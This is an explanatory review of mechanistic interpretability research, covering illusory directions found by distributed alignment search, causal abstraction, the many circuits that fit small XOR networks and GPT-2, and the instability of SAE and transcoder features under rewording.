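The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 comes between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

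Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the position signal. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They ran it once inside the layer 8 MLP and once on the residual stream after that layer. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of 100 per cent means the model has no preference on average, and a larger fall means the preference has reversed.

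| Patched activations | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

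The MLP has 3,072 internal values but passes on only 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions inside it can change without affecting anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the DAS direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident of the right answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect under the same treatment. (Nothing in the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads ignore.)

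They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, much like the random-network tests of heat maps and SAEs, and found a direction with an even stronger effect on the output. The effect of such a patch therefore cannot depend on anything the layer learned, so they expect misleading directions to be common. When one component sends a signal to another through the residual stream, any MLP between them probably contains a direction that seems to carry the signal.

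Successfully editing a fact by changing a layer's weights is also poor evidence of where the model stores that fact. Earlier work had found that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that in a larger GPT-2 model these edits are nearly equivalent, across a range of layers, to intervening on one direction, and can work by activating a dormant pathway.

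### Whether it is an illusion

The group that developed DAS disputed the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that by the test of removing the disconnected part, a faithful direction would count as an illusion too. They applied the test to the third value in the three-value network, which everyone had taken to be the real mechanism. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching an input of 1 with 3 along the remainder raises the output only to 1.4, a fifth of the way to 3.

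The result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along a line requires a direction of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale the remainder. They expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but in this example it removes the discrepancy, because the output becomes 3, as it also does for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0). Without rescaling, the output moves 40 per cent of the way for the misleading direction and 20 per cent for the faithful one. Neither version of the test can therefore identify the right direction in this network, because the output depends on a single direction and every remainder lies along it. GPT-2's MLP passes on 768 dimensions, so remainders there can point in different directions, which gives the test more information.

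Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a network's inputs determine how its activations vary, and that there is no reason for that variation to avoid the dimensions the next layer ignores. In their view, an effect that relies on those dimensions is a fact about the network's geometry, and a good method should be able to find it.

The three-value network gives this argument some support. The directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 2) are at right angles to one another, so they describe the hidden values as well as the original three do. The activation is always zero along the second direction, and the third does not affect the output. The first, the "misleading" direction, carries the input to the output, so in this description it is the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a real network has natural boundaries because attention heads and MLP layers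 do different kinds of work. A description that made the MLP direction look essential would have to mix activations from several of these components.

The two groups also interpret the results differently. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, since they routinely see much higher figures. They point out that the measure of preference can mislead. If the model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component that shifts the preference halfway is significant. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, on factual recall. They argue that because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, it could just learn to produce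 one answer.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the names task. Patching the residual stream after layer 8 flipped 70 per cent of answers and patching the MLP flipped 4 per cent, so the two groups agree on where the position signal is. They disagree about what a successful patch in the MLP would mean. It would show that moving the activations along that direction changes the model's preference, but not that the MLP carries the signal when the model runs normally. The result with random weights is good evidence that it does not.

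### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction applies the same idea to whole algorithms. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's intermediate steps have the same effects as corresponding interventions inside the network. Researchers then say the network implements the algorithm.

In a standard test case, the network receives two pairs of objects and must output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm for this checks whether the left pair matches, stores the result, and compares it with the result for the right pair. For a base input in which only the left pair matches, the algorithm outputs "no". Replacing its stored result with the one from a source input whose left pair does not match changes the output to "yes", because the algorithm now treats neither pair as matching. Researchers make the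 corresponding replacement in the network and check whether its output changes too.

To do so, they need to know where the network stores the intermediate answer. An alignment map, φ, is a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, some of which researchers assign to the algorithm's variable. The replacement, an interchange intervention, has three steps:

1. Apply φ to the activations from the base and the source.
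2. In the base's list, replace the assigned numbers with those from the source.
3. Apply φ in reverse to get activations again, and let the network finish its computation.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the interchange. If φ leaves the activations unchanged, the variable has to be in particular units. If φ is a rotation, the variable can lie along any direction. Patching one direction is the case where only one of the numbers φ outputs is assigned to the variable. DAS trains φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's, and researchers calculate IIA on pairs held out of training.

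High interchange intervention accuracy is weak evidence for an algorithm that claims little about how the network works. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and tested several candidate algorithms at each layer. One of them computed the whole sum in a single step and passed it on. It scored perfectly at all 12 layers, including the early ones, where the three numbers were still separate. An algorithm that added the first two numbers and then the third scored lower in the middle layers, but it made a testable claim about the order of the steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a hypothesis's strength along with its accuracy. They measure strength by how many inputs the hypothesis explains, and they combine algorithms so that different ones can apply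 to different inputs.

### Almost any algorithm fits almost any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function at all. They proved that, for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map matches them perfectly under interchange interventions:

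- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own place.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are enough because the activations identify the input exactly, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's answer after the replacement. The third assumption guarantees that some activations make the network give that answer, and the map can supply them. In effect, the map performs the algorithm and the network outputs the result.

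Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that the second almost surely holds for newly initialised transformers, the family that includes GPT-2 and Pythia, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory, though in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs. Sutter and colleagues emphasise that the theorem establishes only that a matching map exists. It doesn't establish that anyone could learn the map from a limited amount of data or that the map would work on new inputs.

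Their experiments suggest that researchers can learn such maps fairly often. On the task with four objects, the experiments used rotations and then a flexible non-linear map, itself a small reversible neural network. With rotations, the algorithm that compares the two pairs fitted a trained network well in its early layers and much less well in the third. With the non-linear map, it fitted nearly perfectly in every layer, which removed a difference that researchers could have taken as evidence of where the network does the computation. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, where guessing would score 50 per cent because the answers are yes or no.

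Sutter and colleagues tried the names task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. At every size, an algorithm that checks the order of the names fitted the randomly initialised model perfectly. The two smallest models never learn the task, and the algorithm fitted them worse after training than before. The randomly initialised models do not satisfy the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them, and in that respect the experiments are more worrying than the proof. However, the experiments do not show that every algorithm is easy to fit. One algorithm for the four-object task, which copies the first object to an intermediate step, stayed at about 50 per cent even with the non-linear map, perhaps because the map was too small.

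### Restricting the map

Philosophers met a version of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only some mapping between the system's states and the computation's. "Triviality arguments" then persuaded many philosophers that this requirement was too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that lax rules about mappings can lead to too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that it is most useful to approach the question through generalisation and prediction.

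Testing on unfamiliar cases exposes some of the bad maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map for the names task on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. The map had learned something about the particular names rather than a general way to locate their order. But this kind of testing did not expose the problem with Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction in GPT-2, which still shifted the model's preference on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

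The other defence is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The theorem then no longer applies. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability at the task as training progressed, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly perfectly from the start. This gives some reason to trust the simpler maps more. But Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

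Researchers also need a reason to believe that the network stores the variable in the form the restriction allows. A high score with a rotation isn't such a reason, because the search considered only rotations. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a restricted search could miss. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features, but admit that they have no principled way to choose a map in other cases.

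*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that remains even when the restrictions are justified. A language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, so "the man" and "the woman" are both followed by "is". Suppose someone adds a neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no connection to anything later, so the model's behaviour does not change. With invented figures, let the new neuron be −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and let the direction that controls the verb be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The two subjects are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Patching "woman" into "man" along the diagonal between the two directions gives (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. Gender now appears to control the verb's number, even though the gender neuron was added without any connection that could affect the verb.

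The example resembles the three-value network, except that the model always uses the direction that changes the output, so there is no dormant pathway to detect. It also connects two different concepts. Testing on new sentences would not expose the error, because the added neuron registers gender in those too. A rotation can transfer at most half of the difference in gender to the verb, so it needs the gender values to be far apart. A linear map that can also stretch the activations does not have this limit. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, found features of this kind in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

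*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions where several pathways could produce the same behaviour. Makelov and colleagues give a good example in their work on the residual stream. They calculated the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, without searching for one that changes the output, and compared it with the direction that DAS found. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.78, which is weak evidence alone because an equal mixture of the right direction and an unrelated one would score 0.71. However, patching along the calculated direction reduced the preference for the right name by 111.5 per cent and flipped 45.1 per cent of answers.

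Neither kind of false match would pass this check. In the gender example, "man" and "woman" are both singular, so they don't differ along the verb's own direction and a patch has nothing to copy there. In the three-value network, the dormant value is zero for both inputs. But investigators can run the check only if they know which components read the signal, and for this task Wang and colleagues had already worked that out by hand.

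## Many incompatible circuits for one small network

GPT-2 Small has far too many components to test every possible explanation of how it completes a sentence, so researchers look for one that works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead studied networks so small that a computer could check every candidate explanation. They tested whether the usual criteria for accepting an explanation would leave only one, and found that more than 45,000 met the criteria in their main example.

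### The search

The example network computes XOR ("exclusive or"), outputting 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, one output and 18 connections. A network cannot compute XOR in a single step, so it has to combine simpler tests, as a chip combines logic gates. It could check that at least one input is 1, check that the inputs are not both 1, and output 1 if both checks succeed. A full explanation specifies which tests the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

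Researchers usually look for the neurons first or for the tests first. Méloux and colleagues tried both.

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own, with everything else removed. A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's, and 85 circuits had an error of zero. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A reading passed if some threshold divided the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that matched the gate's output for every input. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, which makes 45,543 in total.
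- **Algorithm first.** They took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. The criterion was perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both formulas passed, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

One neuron can have several valid readings because the choice of threshold is free. Méloux and colleagues report detailed results for another XOR network of the same size, including a circuit with 24 readings. Two neurons in this circuit are most active when both inputs are 0 and least active when both are 1. Such a neuron tests for "not both" if the threshold is low and "neither" if it is high. Half of the readings assign "not both" to the first neuron and "neither" to the second, and the other half do the reverse.

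Other readings differ much less. In one, the output neuron gives 1 whenever the first of the two neurons feeding it is 0. In another, the second neuron must also be 1. These rules give different outputs only when both neurons are 0, and no input to the network produces that combination. The algorithm-first search on this network also accepted two formulas that make the same pair of tests with the labels reversed, such as "at least one" in place of "neither". The large totals therefore include minor variants as well as explanations that really conflict. Still, each of the 85 perfect circuits in the main example is a different set of neurons and connections.

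When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are undercounts, because that search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, but training to a much lower error made little difference. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate also had multiple explanations.

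Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers, again only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that a larger network can have the same problem because a small part of it does, but it is weak evidence about language models, which have a different design and learn from far more varied data.

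### Two causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. One is underspecification, where the observations do not rule out enough explanations. The two rules for the output neuron are an example, since ordinary inputs never produce the case where they would differ. Underspecification mainly affects methods that fit a predictor to data, such as probes and SAEs. Researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by limiting a probe's complexity.

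The other cause is overdetermination, a property of the network in which several pathways are each sufficient to produce a behaviour. A causal method may find any of them. In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, an input X is either 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting just one unit to 0 has no effect on the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

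Language models can compensate for a missing part in a similar way. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in sentences about Mary and John, and found backup heads that stay largely inactive until someone disables the main name-copying heads. McGrath and colleagues removed important attention heads or layers from a language model and saw other components make up for the loss, which they named the hydra effect. For the names task, Chen and colleagues identified three connections in GPT-2 and removed them in every combination. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent.

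Unlike units A and B, backup heads do little until the model is damaged. An explanation that omits them may describe the intact model correctly but fail to predict what happens when someone removes a part.

### Why more questions can help and fewer cannot

Once a researcher has specified the questions, the allowed explanations and a measure of error, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* requires, a formula can compare the explanations. If μ is the distribution of questions and D the measure of error, the expected error of an explanation *e* is

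L(e) = E[ D( q(N), Sₑ(q) ) ], with each question q drawn from μ

where *q(N)* is the network's true answer to question *q* and *Sₑ(q)* is the answer that the explanation gives. The best explanation is the one with the lowest expected error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation reaches that minimum, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

The network with units A and B has four possible circuits, depending on which units they include. A circuit treats any unit it leaves out as fixed at 0. Suppose X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the only question is what the network outputs for ordinary inputs, three of the four circuits answer it perfectly. A broader test adds four more questions, about the output when a researcher sets A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1, and weights all five equally.

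| Circuit | Expected error, ordinary inputs only | Expected error, interventions included |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only B fails on two of the new questions. When researchers set A to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit still outputs X. When they set B to 0, the network still outputs X through A, but the circuit outputs 0. The circuit with only A fails in the same way, so the circuit with both units is the unique minimum.

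It might seem that a researcher could get a unique answer by asking a narrower question. But an explanation that answers every question in a large set correctly also answers every question in a smaller one. Removing questions can therefore only add to the list of perfect explanations, and adding questions can only shorten it. (This assumes that at least one allowed explanation answers everything correctly. If none does, the argument does not apply directly.)

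The added tests have to be ones for which the candidates predict different results. Additional ordinary inputs would never distinguish A from B, but setting A to 1 while X is 0 does. The published XOR results show a similar effect. The circuit-first search accepted both ways of assigning "not both" and "neither" to the two neurons. The algorithm-first search, which used interventions on the whole network, accepted only one, though it still left 12 ways to fit a formula to the network.

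In the example with A and B, the network's structure makes it obvious which interventions to try. A large network may have pathways that operate only in some contexts, and how to find the interventions that separate them is then an unsolved problem.

### Circuits that change with the data and the method

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard procedure averages its scores over all the examples of a task and returns one circuit, so a single search cannot report a second mechanism.

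Studies that repeat the search usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the data and search settings for GPT-2 Small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Circuits from random resamples of the same data had an average overlap of 0.56, and those from paraphrased prompts averaged 0.80. Changing the search settings could reduce the overlap much further. In one of the Llama models, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the task of naming a later year than the one in the prompt. Their reported overlap was 0.086, which means they shared only three connections. The two circuits were about equally accurate, and each disagreed with the full model on roughly a fifth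 of the inputs.

Much of this variation is among circuits that describe the full model poorly. The circuits from resampled data disagreed with it on 44 per cent of inputs on average. In this study, Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability from a lack of identifiability. Unstable results are expected if many circuits fit equally well, but they can also come from limited data or from the approximations that make the search fast, and researchers could reduce both of these sources of instability.

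The circuit found also depends on the search method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two methods to six tasks in five language models. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. With that method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. These circuits seem to consist largely of components that the model needs for almost everything. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next.

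Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do the names task with every other connection set to zero. To find a different one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. Both circuits chose the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues' mathematical explanation for such results is that each connection contributes a little to the model's final preference, and in a large model many different subsets of contributions add up to nearly the same total. Small differences in the total don't change the answer as long as the right name stays ahead.

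The experiment does not establish their conclusion that the model contains many alternative mechanisms, all active in normal operation. Each circuit can do the task alone, but the search optimises the choice of connections, and activations in an isolated circuit can differ greatly from those in the whole model. The intact model might therefore not rely on some of these circuits, much as it did not seem to rely on the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found.

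The circuits also have more in common than the low overlap suggests. Across 20 circuits for the names task, 11 connections appeared in every one. Twenty random sets of connections, each as large as a circuit, would almost never share even one. The 11 connections alone achieved over 90 per cent accuracy. They include the three connections from Chen and colleagues' removal test. When the researchers excluded those three from the search, it no longer found a circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the full task, though it did succeed when they split the task into two by the order of the names. No single connection is indispensable, but the model does seem to use some parts more than others.

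### Whether there has to be one answer

Realists about interpretability hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that better evidence will identify it. The example with A and B supports this view, because once the questions included interventions, the only remaining explanation was the correct one, in which the network has two pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that realism may be right, but argues that realists have the most reason to care about identifiability, because they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

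Realists can also reply that circuits that look different may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". The circuits for rare tokens differed from those for common tokens and were larger, but the connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between groups.

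These tests might have missed a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tried them on small models known to use different components for two rules. The tests detected the difference, but they could still miss very small effects or differences in how a component handles particular features. The study also found that a common way of testing circuits can hide how they differ. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection from a component in the circuit, including those the search rejected, and this raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

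Pragmatists doubt that a network needs a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues compare this view to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but make identical predictions. For a pragmatist, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Several explanations can then coexist, particularly if they answer different questions or simplify the network in different ways. Méloux and colleagues deliberately held both the question and the form of explanation fixed, so these differences can't account for the rival explanations they found. A pragmatist can still accept the rivals, but has to check that each one is useful for the purpose at hand. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness, like any other test, needs a null model.

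Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. This can eliminate needlessly complicated candidates, but Méloux and colleagues found that it did not leave a single explanation for their networks. They also ask why one extra neuron should disqualify an entirely different explanation. In the example with A and B, the two smallest perfect circuits are exact mirror images, so any measure of simplicity that treats the units alike gives them the same score. Preferring small circuits would also rule out the circuit with both units, the only one that predicts every intervention correctly.

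### When the choice matters for safety

If two circuits predict the same behaviour in every situation an investigator cares about, it may not matter which one is right. There is no harm in having two formulas that differ only in their labels, or different circuits for copying text that work equally well on all text. The choice matters when the explanations agree on the test data but disagree on new inputs.

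Suppose an output of 1 in the network with A and B is a dangerous action, and units A and B respond to different cues that always appear together in the test data. A circuit containing only A predicts the network's behaviour perfectly on that data. An auditor who relied on it would expect the network to be safe whenever A's cue was absent or A was removed, but in both cases B's cue would still trigger the action.

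More test data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits instead of the usual one, or at least admit that there are several. An auditor who had both the circuit with A and the circuit with B could look for inputs on which they disagree, such as those with only one of the two cues, and run the network on them.

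## Replacement networks whose features change when a sentence is reworded

The circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted were made of the network's own neurons. Single neurons in a large language model are hard to label, so researchers often base their explanations on a replacement network, which is trained to imitate part of the model with a few readable features. If a researcher reports that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, that feature belongs to the replacement network, and the claim holds for the language model only as far as the two networks match.

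SAEs and transcoders are the two main kinds of replacement network. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, while a transcoder receives the activation that enters an MLP layer and tries to return what the MLP would produce from it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here *x* is the activation entering the MLP, TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output, and *z* is its list of features. The sparsity penalty is the same as in an SAE.

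*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, describes the move from SAEs to transcoders as a change from modelling representation to modelling computation. An SAE's description of an activation can be awkward but still valid, whereas a transcoder can match the MLP's outputs using a different method, which may give different results on unfamiliar inputs.

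Olah trained a transcoder to imitate a function that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. About 5 per cent of the training examples were the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this list and produced all three answers at once, whereas the original function computes each one separately. This happened because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

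In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of later MLPs as well as the nearest one. Their largest version for an 18-layer model, with ten million features, predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of test cases. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in, which makes the outputs match exactly but does not guarantee that the mechanisms match. When they made the same change to activations in both networks, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but became less similar over further layers.

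Letting features skip layers can hide the intermediate steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logic network with known steps, a cross-layer transcoder rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps, and that common sparsity penalties can encourage this.

### Twenty features before and after

Researchers usually evaluate replacement networks on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked at what happens to the features when the wording changes and the meaning is supposed to stay the same. They used SAEs and transcoders for five open models: GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each of 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, they picked a target word with many dictionary senses and read the features at that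 word. They reworded the sentences at three levels:

- *Minor* changes replace one word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database.
- *Medium* changes replace every content word before the target with a synonym.
- *Major* changes come from a language model that rephrases the sentence but keeps the target word.

They used the Jaccard index to compare the 20 strongest features before and after the rewording. Two sets of 20 that share 10 features contain 30 different features, so their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. If the sets share only two features, the overlap is 2/38, or 0.05. The table gives the overlap in each replacement network's worst layer.

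| Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The GPT-2 SAE is the least stable, keeping eight or nine of its 20 features after a minor change and about two after a major one. The Gemma 2 SAE keeps about 15 after a minor change. Neither kind of replacement network is consistently more stable, since the transcoder does better than the SAE for GPT-2 but worse for Gemma 2.

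These figures are more pessimistic than they look, because they describe a worst case rather than a typical reworded sentence. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff ran the rewordings through the model and noted the lowest and highest value of every number in the activation. These ranges define a box, which they then searched by computer for the point with the lowest overlap. A box drawn around two sentences' activations, (0, 0) and (1, 1), also contains (0, 1), which neither sentence produced. GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers, so the box contains a vast number of such mixtures, and the worst point may be one that no sentence would produce. The paper's opening illustration, in which an auditor loses sight of the features related to biology, also uses a point found by searching a box.

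Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Features that were active at least half the time nearly always did. Rare features, active between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time, stayed active in 64.5 per cent of cases when the SAE could use 32 features at once, but in only 49.7 per cent when it could use 128. The higher limit also made the reconstructions more accurate, so anyone who chose between the SAEs by reconstruction error would have picked the one whose rare features were less likely to stay active.

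Huang and colleagues trace the losses to the limit of *k* active features. If a feature is just above the cutoff, a small shift in the activation can let a competitor overtake and replace it. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94.1 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for those furthest above it. Additional training to preserve the ranking across paraphrases raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.83 percentage points.

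### Bounding the gap

A search can find a bad case but cannot show that there is no worse one. Ladner and Althoff therefore adapted formal verification, which proves statements about every input in a set, to bound the difference between a model and its replacement network. For one layer and one sentence, the check has four steps:

1. Build the box of activations that contains the recorded rewordings.
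2. Combine the model and the replacement network into a single difference network. For an activation *h*, it returns MLP(*h*) − TC(*h*) for a transcoder, or *h* − SAE(*h*) for an SAE.
3. Pass the whole box through the difference network at once. Where the network bends or curves, the verifier substitutes a straight line with a margin of error wide enough to cover the true values. The resulting region contains every difference that can occur, and usually some that can't.
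4. Check whether every number in that region lies between −δ and δ, and repeat with other values of δ to find a small one that passes.

Suppose that for inputs between 1 and 2 the MLP returns *x* and the transcoder returns 0.8*x* + 0.1. Their difference is 0.2*x* − 0.1, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the verifier can prove δ = 0.3. If it bounded the two outputs separately, it could only prove a bound of 1.1, because it would have to allow for an MLP output of 2 alongside a transcoder output of 0.9, even though no single input produces both. A large bound may therefore mean that the networks differ a lot or that the proof is loose.

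To tell these possibilities apart, Ladner and Althoff also searched for the largest gap they could produce, which gives a lower limit on the true worst case. For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, they typically proved that the gap was less than 1 in every number, about as much as rewording changed the model's own activations. In later layers, both the proven upper limit and the lower limit rose, so the replacement networks do become less accurate there.

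A proven δ covers every activation in the box, including those from untested rewordings, but none outside it. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's box separately and don't prove that activations in one box lead to activations in the next. They also note that a replacement network with too few features may have none for something unsafe in the model. The bound also doesn't test whether the features' labels are correct.

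A small gap also doesn't prove that the two networks use the same method, since δ compares only their outputs, and different procedures can give identical outputs across the whole box. It does rule out some false mechanisms. In Olah's example, a slight change to the first number would alter the transcoder's answers for the other two, which would show up as a gap if the box were large enough and the bound tight enough.

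A large gap may also matter less than it seems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only some of the neurons in Gemma 3 4B's MLPs and trained a simple linear correction to their output. These reduced MLPs reconstructed the original MLPs' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, yet they kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original. Some of what a transcoder reproduces evidently has no effect on the model's behaviour, so δ can include errors that make no difference.

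### When the model changes too

Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer 6 SAE with a penalty on the size of the region that the verifier computes. This reduced the proven bound by about 90 per cent. It also made the SAE sparser, averaging 13.9 active features on the original sentences instead of 74.4, but the SAE reconstructed those sentences slightly less well.

Even so, they could prove only that at least two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain in the top 20. The proof counts a feature as retained only if fewer than 20 others have a highest possible score above its lowest possible score. The true number may be higher, because those extremes need not occur at the same activation.

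They attribute the poor result mainly to GPT-2, because the retrained SAE is much closer to the model and GPT-2 is itself sensitive to wording, changing its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the minor rewordings. If the model computes something different after a rewording, a faithful replacement network should show different features. Ladner and Althoff make a related point with an imaginary replacement network that always activates the same features. It would have a perfect overlap of 1 but reveal nothing about the model.

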